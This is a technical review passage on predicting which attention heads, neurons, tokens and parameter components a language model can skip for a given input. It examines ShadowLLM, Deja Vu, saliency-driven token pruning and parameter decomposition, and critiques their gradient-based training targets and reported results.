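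## ShadowLLM: predicting which heads and neurons matter

Static pruning can use scores computed once, in advance, but contextual sparsity needs new scores for every prompt, before most of the model has run. The gradient-times-activation score isn't available at that point because its gradient requires a backward pass, which can start only after the full forward pass that skipping units is meant to shorten. If F is the loss, the score also depends on the correct answer, which isn't known at inference time. Using a logit instead of the loss would remove the need for the correct answer, but not for the backward pass.

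One way around this is to compute scores in advance on example prompts and train an importance predictor, a small network that estimates the scores from numbers available early in the forward pass. How well this works depends on which scores the predictor is trained on and how accurately it can learn to estimate them.

### Deja Vu and activation size

Contextual sparsity can save time only if a large part of the model is unnecessary for any one input. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Deja Vu*, tested this on OPT language models with 30 to 175 billion parameters. They ran each input twice, first recording which heads and neurons produced large outputs, then using only those. The two passes gave similar predictions, although the second could skip up to 80 percent of the heads and 95 percent of the neurons. Different inputs needed different heads and neurons, so permanently deleting the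 skipped ones would not have worked.

This test saves no time, because the first pass still runs everything. Deja Vu therefore trains a small two-layer network for each block of the model to predict which units' outputs will exceed a threshold. The training inputs were 500 random samples of web text. The prediction has to be fast, since one block of neurons in OPT-175B takes only 0.2 milliseconds to run. To keep the prediction from delaying the model, Deja Vu predicts one layer ahead while the current layer is still running. This is possible because the residual stream changes slowly, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 between consecutive layers of OPT-175B after the first layer.

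Deja Vu could skip about 75 percent of OPT-175B before accuracy fell, and at that level the model generated text 1.8 to 2 times as fast as with Nvidia's optimised software. Most of the saving comes from not loading the skipped units' weights from memory. Liu and colleagues estimate that generating 128 tokens takes 2,600 milliseconds of loading weights and only 18 milliseconds of arithmetic.

Activation size is a good target for OPT's neurons, which use ReLU, because ablating a neuron with zero activation has no effect. But size is a weaker guide to which active neurons matter, and to which heads matter, since a head's output is rarely zero.

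### From activation size to the gradient score

Akhauri, AbouElhamayed and colleagues (2024), in *ShadowLLM*, kept the idea of a predictor but changed its target. For a head with output A and a loss L, the score on one prompt is

head score = Σ |Aᵢ · ∂L/∂Aᵢ|

ShadowLLM calls this gradient-times-activation criterion "plainact". Unlike Michel and colleagues' version, it takes the absolute value of each product before summing, so it gives only an upper bound on the size of the first-order effect of removing a head.

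For neurons, ShadowLLM applies the same formula to the incoming weights instead of the activation. On a single token in a ReLU network, the signed scores of those weights and the bias add up to the neuron's own score, but this equality can fail when the scores are made absolute. Suppose two incoming weights contribute +5 and −4 to a neuron's total, and the gradient is 1. The neuron's activation and its own score are both 1, but its weights score 5 + 4 = 9. A neuron can therefore rank high because large contributions nearly cancel. It can also rank too low, because a weight's gradient adds up over all the tokens in a prompt, and a neuron that raises the loss at one token may lower it at another.

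The pipeline has four steps:

1. Take 2,720 examples with known answers from seven tasks, each with five solved examples in the prompt.
2. Run a forward and a backward pass on each one, and record the score of every head and neuron.
3. Train a predictor to minimise the squared error of its estimates. Its input is the first attention layer's output at the last token. It has one hidden layer of 2,048 ReLU units and one output for every head and neuron in the model.
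4. When the model is in use, run the first layer in full, apply the predictor once, and skip the units with the lowest predicted scores in the later layers.

Because one prediction covers the whole model, ShadowLLM can rank all units together and remove more of them from the less important layers. On OPT-1.3B, this generally gave better perplexity than removing the same share from every layer.

The first attention layer has already mixed information from the earlier tokens into the last one, which makes it less risky to base every prediction on that layer's output. Akhauri and colleagues also tried a small transformer that takes in the whole prompt. It ranked the heads about as well, but took as much computation as a full attention layer. Some context seems necessary, since OPT-175B lost accuracy even at 50 percent sparsity when Liu and colleagues chose units using only the original word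 vectors, before any attention.

### Choosing a target that can be learned

Akhauri and colleagues compared the score with several other criteria, including activation size, gradient size and a second-order criterion called GraSP. They averaged each criterion over the examples, permanently removed the lowest-ranked units from OPT-1.3B, and measured accuracy on the seven tasks and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Criteria that combine activations with gradients did best overall. The Fisher variant, which averages the squares of the products, gave the best perplexity up to 50 percent sparsity.

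ShadowLLM then trained a predictor for each criterion and compared predicted with true rankings on 680 examples. The Fisher variant was hard to predict, with a rank correlation below 0.7, and so was GraSP, with about four times as many outliers as plainact. As a compromise, ShadowLLM used plainact as the training target because it was easier for a small network to learn and still preserved the model well.

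The Fisher variant's low correlation may be due more to the loss function than to the criterion. Suppose three units have absolute scores of 1, 2 and 10, which become 1, 4 and 100 when squared. If the predictor is 10 percent off on the largest unit and predicts zero for the middle one, the squared errors are 1 and 4 for the absolute scores, but 100 and 16 for the squared scores. With squared scores, training therefore reduces the loss more by correcting the largest score than by detecting the middle unit. Training on the square root or logarithm of the Fisher score would reduce this problem and keep the order. Some token-pruning methods use ranking losses, which train on the order directly.

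A high rank correlation can also overstate how well a predictor has learned the prompt's effect, because some units matter on every prompt. Suppose nine tenths of the variance in scores comes from fixed differences between units and one tenth from the prompt. A predictor that ignores the prompt and outputs each unit's average score would then have a correlation of about 0.95 with the true scores, so a predictor should be compared with those averages. At least for heads, importance does depend on the prompt. Over 5,000 inputs to OPT-1.3B, the heads' ranks changed considerably, most in the early and late layers.

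The comparison of criteria has a similar weakness because it used permanent deletion. A criterion can work well on average over many prompts and still work poorly for selecting units on a single prompt.

### What the reported gains measure

In the most direct comparison in *ShadowLLM*, on OPT-13B at 50 percent sparsity, accuracy improves by much less than the "over 15%" claimed in the abstract. Accuracy is averaged over the seven tasks, without solved examples in the prompt.

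| Method | Accuracy (%) | Latency (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 58.32 | 2,609 |
| Same units skipped for every input | 55.34 | 2,014 |
| Deja Vu-style predictors | 59.28 | 2,981 |
| ShadowLLM | 61.19 | 2,562 |

ShadowLLM leads the Deja Vu-style predictors by 1.91 percentage points, a relative gain of about 3 percent. The abstract does not give the sparsity level for its own figure, which probably comes from heavier pruning, where a poor criterion does more damage.

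The last two rows differ in both the target and the design of the predictor. The 14 percent latency gain must come from the design, because the target affects only training. Compared with skipping a fixed set of units, the Deja Vu-style predictors added 967 milliseconds and the single predictor added 548. Little of that difference comes from arithmetic, because the single predictor needs only about 20 percent fewer operations, since most of them compute an output for every unit. But it also replaces many separate GPU calls with one.

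The cause of the accuracy gain is less clear. Akhauri and colleagues attribute it largely to the better target, and they note that Deja Vu-style predictors also become more accurate when trained on plainact. The results for permanent deletion, which involved no predictor, also support this explanation. But the table doesn't include a ShadowLLM-style single predictor trained on activation size, which would separate the effect of the target from that of the predictor design. Akhauri and colleagues also used their own version of the Deja Vu-style predictors, which they trained on the same task examples as ShadowLLM instead of on web text.

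Both methods may have beaten the full model because their predictors had learned which units are active or important on examples from the same seven tasks used in the test. This partly specialised the sparse model for those tasks. Skipping units to imitate the full model can at best preserve its behaviour, so a gain over it is not evidence that the scores are accurate.

The speed gain over the full model is also only 2 percent, and the Deja Vu-style version was slower than the full model. Liu and colleagues doubled the speed of a model 13 times larger by skipping about 75 percent of it. The predictor takes up a smaller share of the running time when there is more to skip.

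### What squared-error training learns

A predictor's input doesn't determine the score exactly. Many prompts produce similar outputs in the first layer, the correct answers differ, and small changes to a prompt can make the gradient jump. With squared error, the best prediction is the average score over all the cases that share the same input. If that average is m, a prediction p has an expected squared error of

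(p − m)² + variance of the score

The variance doesn't depend on p, so the error is lowest at p = m.

For a signed score, this removes random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose the score equals a unit's true effect, plus a fixed bias, plus noise that averages zero. The noise drops out of m, but the bias stays. A unit with an effect of 0.5 and a bias of −0.2 gets a prediction of 0.3, however many examples the predictor has seen. Attribution patching's errors recur from prompt to prompt, as this bias does.

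Noise no longer averages out when the scores are absolute values. If a unit has no effect and its score is only noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average absolute score is about 0.8. The table shows what a perfectly trained predictor would output for four units with normally distributed noise.

| True effect | Standard deviation of noise | Signed target | Absolute target | Squared target |
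|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 2.00 |

With an absolute or squared target, the useless but noisy unit ranks above the reliable unit with an effect of 0.5. More training data would not help, because the predictor has learned its target correctly. Ranking errors arise when some units are noisier than others. If all units were equally noisy, their ranking by effect would stay the same, though the gaps between them would shrink.

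ShadowLLM makes this worse by taking absolute values before summing. A head in OPT-1.3B outputs 64 numbers per token. If each product contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise alone gives a sum of about 51 (64 × 0.8). Summing first would leave noise with a standard deviation of 8 and an average absolute value of about 6.4.

Predicting signed scores and taking the absolute value afterwards does not solve the problem when F is the loss, because if the model's probabilities are accurate, the predictor would learn to output zero everywhere. Suppose a model accurately gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" a probability of 0.1, and one unit adds 1 to the logit of "yes". The unit's score is −0.1 when the answer is "yes", because it lowers the loss, and +0.9 when the answer is "no". The average is 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. The same happens with every unit and every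 prompt when the probabilities are accurate, because the average slope of the loss is then minus the sum of the slopes of all the probabilities. That sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1.

A signed average therefore removes some real variation, since the unit in this example does affect the loss, in a direction that depends on the answer. Its average squared score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Half of that, 0.045, is the curvature-based estimate of how much removing the unit would raise the average loss, and the true increase is 0.059. Molchanov and colleagues used the same argument, though not for a single prompt, to justify squared scores for pruning, and it may help explain why the Fisher variant gave the best perplexity. The average absolute score, 0.18, instead measures how far the loss moves for a typical answer.

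An absolute or squared target mixes real variation between answers with error in the estimate, and the two can't be separated using the target alone. A signed target avoids this only if F doesn't depend on the answer, for example when F is the logit of the model's preferred word.

### Training on noisy labels

In *Stochastic Amortization*, Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied the same question for other importance scores, mainly the Shapley value, which takes too long to compute exactly when there are many inputs. They trained networks to predict these scores with a squared-error loss, using quick, noisy estimates as the training targets.

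Covert and colleagues prove that if a predictor's distance from the *average* label is d and the bias of the labels is b, both measured as root mean squares, then its error relative to the true scores lies between |d − b| and d + b. A predictor that has learned the average label perfectly therefore has an error of b, and it recovers the true scores only if the labels are unbiased. Given d and b, the bounds don't depend on the variance of the labels. However, they show that more variance slows training for linear models, and they expect the same of neural networks.

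Their experiments support this. One network learned to score 196 patches of each photograph from labels estimated with 512 samples per image. Its predictions were much more accurate than those labels and about as accurate as estimates from 10,000 to 40,000 samples. Labels from another estimator, known to be biased, led to poor predictions. When the task was to value each training image by its effect on a classifier, the noisiest labels had a correlation of 0.58 with the true values, and the trained network's predictions had a correlation of 0.81.

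A predictor can therefore be more accurate than its labels, but only if the labels' errors average out. If the true score is meant to be the ablation effect, the errors in ShadowLLM's labels don't average out, because the first-order estimate is biased and taking its absolute value turns some of the noise into further bias. The bias in the first-order estimate can affect whole kinds of task. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared ways of finding the heads and MLP layers behind a behaviour. Gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients on matching verbs to subjects, but on four kinds of arithmetic it scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20.

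The amount of data also matters. In Covert and colleagues' image-valuation experiment, training improved the correlation only with 5,000 or more examples. ShadowLLM had 2,720 examples, and each output has its own 2,048 weights in the last layer, so the predictor can fit much of the noise in each unit's scores instead of averaging it out. Akhauri and colleagues acknowledge that more examples might help.

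### Targets since 2024

Several later systems again used activation size, which can be measured without a backward pass or correct answers. In *Polar Sparsity*, Shrestha, Settlemyer and colleagues (2025) trained predictors on 400,000 tokens to identify the heads with the largest outputs and the neurons that are active. They focused on serving many users at once. A neuron can be skipped only if no prompt in the batch uses it, so skipping neurons stops helping as batches grow. Skipping heads still helps because attention is computed separately for each prompt. Their system generated text up to 2.2 times as fast as the full model.

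*Fast Forward* (Gautam, Gagrani et al., 2026) also uses activation size, but treats the prediction as a classification problem. The more active half of the neurons is labeled 1 and the rest 0, with the largest activations counting up to 32 times as much in the loss. This limits the influence of outliers. A second small network learns to correct the error that skipping neurons causes in each layer's output, so the selection does not have to be perfect.

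Models with ReLU neurons can do without a trained predictor. *SVDP* (Serbin, Koshkin and colleagues, 2026) approximates the matrix that determines which neurons are active with a smaller one, then adjusts a threshold for each neuron. The adjustment gives more weight to wrongly skipping a neuron if its activation and outgoing weights are large. On a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using a Deja Vu predictor barely changed the score on easy science questions (75.2 percent, against 75.4 for the full model), but it cut the score on writing short programs from 17.7 to 2.4 percent, while SVDP kept that score at 17.7. Small errors matter less when a model chooses between given answers than when it writes a program, which a single wrong token can ruin. All seven of ShadowLLM's tasks offer a choice of answers, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well the sparse model would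 write code.

*TopK-Guided* (Agarwalla and Lin, 2026) also uses no predictor. It sets small activations to zero as the model runs and varies how many it keeps by token and layer.

*GLASS* (2025) keeps the gradient score, but as a fixed measure of each neuron's general importance. It computes this score in advance and combines it with activations from the current prompt, so it does not have to predict the score, but the gradient part is the same for every prompt. Some of ShadowLLM's developers chose a different training target for their next predictor, *TokenButler* (Akhauri, AbouElhamayed and colleagues, 2025). It predicts which earlier tokens a model will attend to, and is trained on the model's own attention weights.

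Other systems train the predictor without importance labels. *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) trains it together with the language model on next-word prediction. *Continual LLM Upcycling* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) first trains the predictor to imitate the model's existing gates, the signals that scale each neuron, then replaces the gates with the predictor and trains it on the language-modelling loss. The final model keeps 16 of every 64 neurons. It did better on 21 of 26 benchmark results than a comparable model that kept only its largest activations, but the comparison favours the trained predictor because the other model had no training after it became sparse. *SAS* (2026) compares imitation and next-word prediction more directly, as ways to train a selector that chooses blocks of earlier text. The selector trained on next-word prediction captured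 less of each layer's attention than the one trained to imitate attention, but across all layers its choices matched full attention better.

Training through the loss still uses the gradient-times-activation score. If a predictor outputs a gate g that multiplies a unit's activation, the derivative of the loss with respect to g is the unit's signed score divided by g. Each training step therefore moves the gate according to the current score, rather than training the predictor to reproduce a stored one. The scores are recomputed as the set of active units changes, so they account for the units already skipped. Because the scores keep their signs, their noise averages out over many steps. The scores themselves don't average to zero for every unit, because skipping units makes the model's probabilities less accurate, which leaves an error that the gates can reduce.

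## Saliency-driven token pruning

A model can also save computation by skipping part of its prompt. Every layer processes every token, and attention computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. When a prompt grows 32-fold, from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, Mistral-7B needs 122 times as many operations to process it. Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Saliency-driven Dynamic Token Pruning for Large Language Models*, train small modules that drop tokens partway through the model. The modules' training target is the gradient-times-activation score of each token's hidden state, its vector in the residual stream.

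Saliency-driven token pruning started from an observation about Llama2-7B. A token counted as important at a given layer if its saliency score was more than a tenth of the highest score there. Few tokens qualified, and fewer still in deeper layers. Tokens that were unimportant in one layer mostly stayed unimportant in later ones, so dropping them permanently seemed safe.

### Two stages of training

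In the first stage, the model runs on the full prompt. A backward pass then gives a score for each token at each layer that has a pruning module:

saliency = ∂T/∂x · x

Here x is the token's hidden state and T is the output of the network.

The pruning modules operate only in the second stage. Each is a two-layer network that uses a token's hidden state to determine whether to keep the token. During training, a mask stops other tokens from attending to the dropped ones, to simulate their removal. Training minimises the sum of three losses: the squared error between the modules' outputs and the saliency scores, a ranking loss on the same scores, and the model's ordinary next-word prediction loss. The paper says at one point that the prediction loss trains the entire transformer, but in the experiments the original weights stay frozen and only the modules are trained. The training data is Dolly,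 a set of 15,000 instructions with responses.

In use, ten modules each keep 90 percent of the tokens that reach them, so 35 percent (0.9¹⁰) remain at the end. The reported 65 percent pruning rate applies only to the last layers, but the model processes about 62 percent of the tokens on average across all layers. It always keeps the first four tokens and the most recent 10 percent.

In Tao and colleagues' method, all the saliency scores come from the full prompt, even those for the tenth module, which runs after 61 percent of the tokens have been pruned. Only the next-word loss takes the missing tokens into account, so the scores can be out of date. Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?*, deleted tokens one at a time from models' written reasoning, each time choosing the token whose removal lowered the text's likelihood least. Rankings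 from the complete text predicted later deletions less well than rankings recomputed as tokens were deleted.

### Order instead of value

Because each module keeps a fixed share of tokens, only the ranking of their predicted saliencies affects which ones it keeps. Suppose four tokens have saliencies of 10, 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the module must drop one. If the predictions are 7, 1, 0.9 and 0.1, the total squared error is 9, but the module still drops the right token. If they are 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.9, the error is only 1.28, but the module drops the third token instead of the fourth.

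The ranking loss trains the order directly. For two tokens with predicted scores p₁ and p₂, it is

loss = log(1 + e^(−s(p₁ − p₂)))

where s is +1 if the first token has the higher saliency and −1 if the second does. The total adds this up over every pair of tokens.

Suppose the saliencies are 0.9 and 0.2, so s = 1. If the module predicts 0.3 and 0.5, the order is wrong and the loss is log(1 + e^0.2) = 0.80. Swapping the predictions lowers the loss to 0.60, and predictions of 3 and 0 lower it to 0.05. The ranking loss keeps falling as the gap between the predictions widens, whereas the squared error is smallest when the gap is 0.7.

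The published formula gives all three losses equal weight, but it sums the ranking loss over pairs of tokens and averages the squared error over tokens. A 1,000-token prompt has 499,500 pairs, so a module that gives every token the same score has a ranking loss of about 346,000. Unless the code rescales the losses, the ranking loss would dominate training.

The ranking loss does not depend on how far apart two saliencies are. Misordering tokens with saliencies of 10 and 0.1 adds the same penalty as misordering tokens with 0.11 and 0.10, whose order may be noise. The loss also weights all pairs equally, though most don't affect which tokens are pruned. When a module keeps 900 of 1,000 tokens, only 90,000 pairs, or 18 percent, match a token to keep with a token to prune.

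The ranking loss also reduces the influence of rare but large scores. Suppose token A always has a saliency of 0.1, while token B has 0 in nine cases out of ten and 10 in the tenth, and the module can't tell these cases apart. A module trained on squared error predicts the averages, 0.1 and 1, and ranks B higher. One trained with the ranking loss ranks A higher, because A has the higher score in nine cases out of ten. That is a mistake if B is crucial in the tenth case, but an advantage if the 10 is an artefact of an unstable gradient. Neither loss corrects a bias that recurs across examples, as the analysis of ShadowLLM's squared-error training showed.

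### Speed and accuracy

Without pruning, Mistral-7B took 63.7 seconds to read a 128,000-token prompt and generate 128 tokens. Pruning cut this to 36.4 seconds, a speedup of 1.75 times, and reduced memory use from 65 to 43 gigabytes. With a 4,000-token prompt, the speedup was only 1.08 times. These tests used prompts padded to a set length and did not measure accuracy.

Tao and colleagues measured accuracy on LongBench, a collection of tasks with long prompts. Mistral-7B averaged 42.34 without pruning and 39.82 with their pruning method. LLMLingua-2, which uses a separate, smaller language model to shorten the prompt beforehand, averaged 35.16 at the same average compression. Their method averaged 40.98 with half as many pruning modules.

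The next table shows results by task type. The full method has two values because the paper reports it in both the main comparison and the ablation study.

| Task | Unpruned | LLMLingua-2 | Full method | Without ranking loss | Without either saliency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on one document | 36.66 | 31.35 | 32.70, 32.65 | 32.23 | 31.94 |
| Questions on several documents | 29.88 | 30.57 | 27.74, 27.28 | 26.51 | 26.16 |
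| Summaries | 28.26 | 27.29 | 26.65, 26.60 | 26.32 | 26.59 |
| Tasks with solved examples | 66.95 | 52.29 | 62.74, 62.63 | 61.91 | 62.00 |
| Code | 53.74 | 33.87 | 53.99, 53.81 | 53.34 | 53.59 |

LLMLingua-2 did better than Tao and colleagues' method on summaries and on questions about several documents, but much worse on code and on tasks with solved examples. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saliency, because the two methods also remove tokens at different points. LLMLingua-2 deletes them before the first layer. In Tao and colleagues' method, the early layers process the whole prompt and can copy information from a token before a module drops it. The rule that protects the most recent tokens probably also helps with code, where the last lines show what to write next.

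On eight tasks with shorter prompts, pruning hardly changed average accuracy. It went from 71.39 to 71.24 percent for Mistral-7B, from 54.03 to 53.90 for BLOOM-7B, and from 58.62 to 59.88 for Llama2-7B.

### What the saliency target adds

Most of this performance does not depend on the saliency scores. On four of the short tasks, Llama2-7B averaged 66.82 percent with the full method, 66.27 without the ranking loss, and 65.93 without either saliency loss. The last version was trained only with the next-word loss and a constraint on how many tokens to drop.

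The unpruned model averages 66.91 on the same tasks, so by this measure the saliency losses recover 0.89 of the 0.98 points lost when pruning without them. But more than half of that recovery comes from COPA, where the score rose from 83 to 85 on 100 questions, and two extra correct answers are weak evidence.

On LongBench, the full method averages 40.6 across the five task types in the ablation study. The average is 40.1 without either saliency loss and 35.1 for LLMLingua-2, so about nine tenths of the lead over LLMLingua-2 remains without the saliency target. Training with only the squared-error saliency loss did not raise the average, and made three of the five results slightly worse. The 0.5-point gain appeared when Tao and colleagues added the ranking loss.

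Removing both saliency losses changes the results by at most 1.12 points. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell whether differences of this size exceed chance. Its two values for the full method differ by up to 0.46 points, although they appear to describe the same configuration.

Even without the saliency losses, the modules learn from a form of the gradient-times-activation score, because the gradient of the next-word loss reaches them through the mask that gates each token. The ablation therefore mostly tests whether stored scores add anything to that gradient.

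Tao and colleagues also did not mask tokens one at a time and compare the measured effects with the saliencies, nor did they train the modules on another target, such as attention. Their results show that the complete system works, but not that saliency identifies the tokens whose removal would do the most harm.

### An incompletely defined score

The paper doesn't specify what T is, though it must be a single number, such as the logit of the next word or the loss on the response. It also doesn't specify whether the score keeps its sign. If the score is signed and T is a logit, the modules drop tokens that strongly lower that logit before tokens that have no effect on it. One of the two papers it cites for the measure is Kindermans and colleagues' paper on the unreliability of saliency methods, in which gradient times input fails the constant-shift test.

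It is also unclear how the thousands of products for one hidden state are combined into one score. Adding them up with their signs measures the effect of shrinking the whole state slightly, but Llama 2 and Mistral normalise a hidden state before each layer uses it. This undoes the shrinkage, just as batch normalisation undid the effect of Molchanov and colleagues' gates.

Suppose T is the logit of the next word. Just before the last layer, an earlier token can affect T only through that layer's attention, which reads the token's state after normalisation has removed its scale. The token's signed score is therefore practically zero, however much the layer depends on that token. In earlier layers, the score reflects only the state's size relative to what later layers add to it. This may partly explain why fewer tokens seemed important in deeper layers.

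Taking absolute values before adding avoids these zeros, but the sum then no longer estimates the effect of removing anything. Zero is also a questionable baseline for a token, because a token with a hidden state of zero would still take up some attention, whereas when a module drops a token, its attention weight passes to the others.

### Fisher scores

Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, propose a score based on the Fisher information, which also underlies the squared scores used in pruning. It measures how strongly small changes to a token's hidden state, in any direction, affect the predicted probabilities of the next word. An equivalent definition is

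Fisher score = Σ p(y) · |∂ log p(y)/∂x|²

where the sum runs over every possible next word y and the bars denote the length of the gradient. The score needs no correct answer, and normalisation does not force it to zero because it covers all directions. But it leaves out the hidden state itself, so it measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

Mudarisov and colleagues removed 5 to 30 percent of the updates that layers make to individual tokens in ten models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. Choosing the updates by Fisher score raised the loss far less than choosing at random, and slightly less than choosing by attention or by gradient times activation, an improvement they call "modest, consistent". Their version of gradient times activation sums absolute values, so the comparison does not cover the signed score. Removing a token's update also differs from dropping the token, because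 after its update is removed, other tokens can still attend to the token.

They accept that gradient scores may do as well or better in some cases. When they made small random changes to hidden states, the first-order term alone predicted the change in the ordinary loss almost as well as it did with the Fisher term added. They did not train a predictor on the Fisher score, and doing so could take a lot of computation. Estimating all their Fisher-based quantities for Llama-2-7B on 32 passages of 512 tokens took about four GPU hours.

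### Attention as a target

Attention needs no backward pass, and several recent methods use it as a training target. *Learning to Predict Middle-Layer Attention in MLLMs for Visual Token Pruning* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about images. Attention from the question to the image was most useful in the middle layers, but the best layer varied by question. For each training example, the method therefore runs the model twice, once with the real question and once with "What is shown in this image?", and chooses the layer whose attention differs most between the two runs. A small predictor learns to reproduce that layer's attention from the inputs to the language model, which stays frozen.

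LLaVA-NeXT-7B kept 97.5 percent of its performance and ran 3.09 times as fast when pruned from 2,880 image tokens to 160. The exact choice of target again mattered little. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a related model, was pruned from 576 image tokens to 64. It kept 97.4 percent of its performance with predictors trained on a different layer for each example, and 96.6 percent with predictors trained on the best fixed layer.

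Two tokens can both receive high attention while carrying the same information, so Sun and colleagues also favour tokens that differ from those already chosen. This raised performance from 94.2 to 95.5 percent with 32 tokens, but only from 98.0 to 98.3 percent with 128.

For text, *IndexMem* (2026) trains a small scorer to match a model's attention. It leaves the first few tokens out of the loss because their consistently large attention weights would dominate training. *Learning to Evict from Key-Value Cache* (2026) ranks tokens by how much attention they will receive later. It trains on the error that a ranking causes at every possible memory size, rather than on the number of misordered pairs.

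### Attention multiplied by its gradient

The method closest to Tao and colleagues' also comes from work on image models. In *Task-Related Token Compression in Multimodal Large Language Models from an Explainability Perspective*, Lei, Gu and colleagues (2025) multiply each attention weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero, average over heads and combine the results across layers. This gives each image token a score for its relevance to the model's answer. A small convolutional network then learns to predict the scores from the first layer's attention. Before training, Lei and colleagues set the lower half of the scores to zero, so the network learns the relative scores of the important tokens and ignores the order of the rest.

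They also tested what the gradient contributes. Keeping half of the image tokens according to gradient-weighted relevance preserved 98.8 percent of performance for LLaVA-OneVision, 99.3 percent for Qwen2-VL and 99.1 percent for VILA1.5, compared with 97.3, 96.3 and 96.9 percent when averaging the heads without gradient weights. This is clearer evidence for a gradient-based token target than Tao and colleagues' ablation, because only the weighting of the heads changed.

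These figures are for the relevance scores themselves, and the trained predictor did worse. On three image tests with a quarter of the tokens, LLaVA-OneVision retained 97.8 percent of its performance when tokens were selected by the true scores and about 90 percent when they were selected by the predictor. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 97.7 and about 91 percent. The true scores have an advantage because Lei and colleagues compute them after the model has produced its answer, while the predictor uses only the first layer's attention. They did not train a second predictor on plain averaged attention, which would show whether using the gradient still helps when a predictor replaces the true scores.

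## Learning importance from interventions

A predictor trained on gradient scores, such as ShadowLLM's, can at best reproduce those scores, including any errors that recur across examples. A predictor can instead learn from ablations. It proposes which units the model does not need for a given input, the training program removes them, and any change in the output counts as an error. One line of research used gradient scores in its training loop before switching to this approach.

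### Choosing components by their gradients

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method for splitting a network into mechanisms, parts that each do one job. A mechanism can involve many neurons in several layers, and one neuron can serve many mechanisms, so the method divides up the weights instead of the neurons. It learns a set of components, each containing a number for every weight. The components should add up to the original weights, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. Each component should also be simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank (they combine their inputs in only a few independent ways).

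Each training step first estimates how much every component matters for the current input. Removing a component subtracts its values from the weights. To first order, the resulting change in an output is found by multiplying each value by the output's gradient with respect to the corresponding weight and adding up the products. This is the gradient-times-activation score, applied to part of the weights instead of an activation. For example, if y = wx and the weight w = 3 is the sum of two components, 2 and 1, then at x = 2 the gradient of y with respect to w is 2, and the components' scores are 4 and 2. A network with several outputs needs a backward pass for each one, and the method takes the root mean square of the resulting scores.

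The network then runs again with only the k highest-scoring components, and training adjusts those components until the output matches the original. The score therefore determines which components are trained on an input. If the wrong component is selected, it is trained to perform another component's function, which should raise its score on similar inputs.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network compresses 5 inputs into 2 numbers, or 40 into 10, and then reconstructs them. Each column of its weight matrix handles one input, so the columns are the expected components. The learned components closely matched the columns in direction, with cosine similarities above 0.99, but were 7 to 11 percent too short. Another network computes x + ReLU(x) for 100 separate inputs with only 50 neurons, and the method found a component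 for each input. When the neurons were spread over two layers, the method still worked but made more errors.

### How far the gradients were to blame

Every component took as much memory as the whole network, so the method was practical only for toy models. It also needed extensive tuning, and both higher and lower values of k, the average number of components used per example, caused errors. In the network with 100 inputs, an average of one input was active at a time. With k at 1.28, the method often had to use more components than there were active inputs, and it spread some functions over several components. With k at 1, some components implemented two functions.

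Restricting the components to rank one almost eliminated the first of these errors in the two-layer network, even though the method still selected components by their gradients, so that error came mostly from k and the shape of the components. Braun and colleagues mention the gradient scores only as one possible reason for the lack of robustness, and suggest replacing them with integrated gradients or learned masks.

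Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, attributed more of the problem to the scores. They list four likely reasons why their new method is more robust: it has no k to choose, every component can learn from every input, it needs no rank penalty (which had shrunk the components), and it does not use first-order scores. They argue that systematic errors in the scores bias the training, which can be "catastrophic" when the correct decomposition is a very narrow target. But the new method made all four changes at once, so its success does not show how much the gradient scores contributed to the problem.

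### Random ablations

Stochastic parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each is the product of a column and a row of numbers, so a subcomponent of a 50 × 1,000 matrix takes 1,050 numbers to specify instead of 50,000.

Every subcomponent has an importance g between 0 and 1, which depends on the input. An importance of 1 means that the subcomponent has to stay intact, and 0 means that the network can do without any part of it. During training, the program multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

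m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask can therefore take any value from g to 1.

Suppose a weight of 3 is the sum of two subcomponents, 2 and 1, and the output is min(1, wx) at x = 1. The output is flat at w = 3, so both gradient scores are zero. Removing either subcomponent alone also changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0. Importances of 0.5 and 0 are correct here, because half of the first subcomponent is enough to keep the output at 1. If r is 0.4 for the first and 0.3 for the second, the masks are 0.7 and 0.3, the weight is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, and the output is still 1. If both importances were 0, a quarter of random masks would push the weight below 1 and change the output.

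A very small network predicts each subcomponent's importance from a single number measuring how strongly the layer's input activates that subcomponent. Training penalises any difference between the masked and the original output. This penalty alone would push every importance to 1, because an unmasked network matches the original. A second penalty therefore adds up all the importances, each raised to a power p. A third keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights.

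The masks have to be random because checking that the important parts work on their own isn't enough. Braun and colleagues give a counterexample in which the components are several unrelated networks, each good at one task, plus a last component equal to the original weights minus the sum of the others. These components sum to the original weights, and one of them is enough for each task, but they reveal nothing about how the original network works. Removing the supposedly unused components partially and in random combinations would expose the problem.

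Training still uses the gradient-times-activation score. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to a mask is the sum, over the subcomponent's weights, of each weight times its gradient, which is the score that attribution-based decomposition used. Here, however, the gradient is computed in a partly ablated network. In the intact network, every gradient would be zero, as happens when attribution patching uses the KL divergence. Bias in the gradient also matters less, because the final test of an importance is how an actual ablation changes the output.

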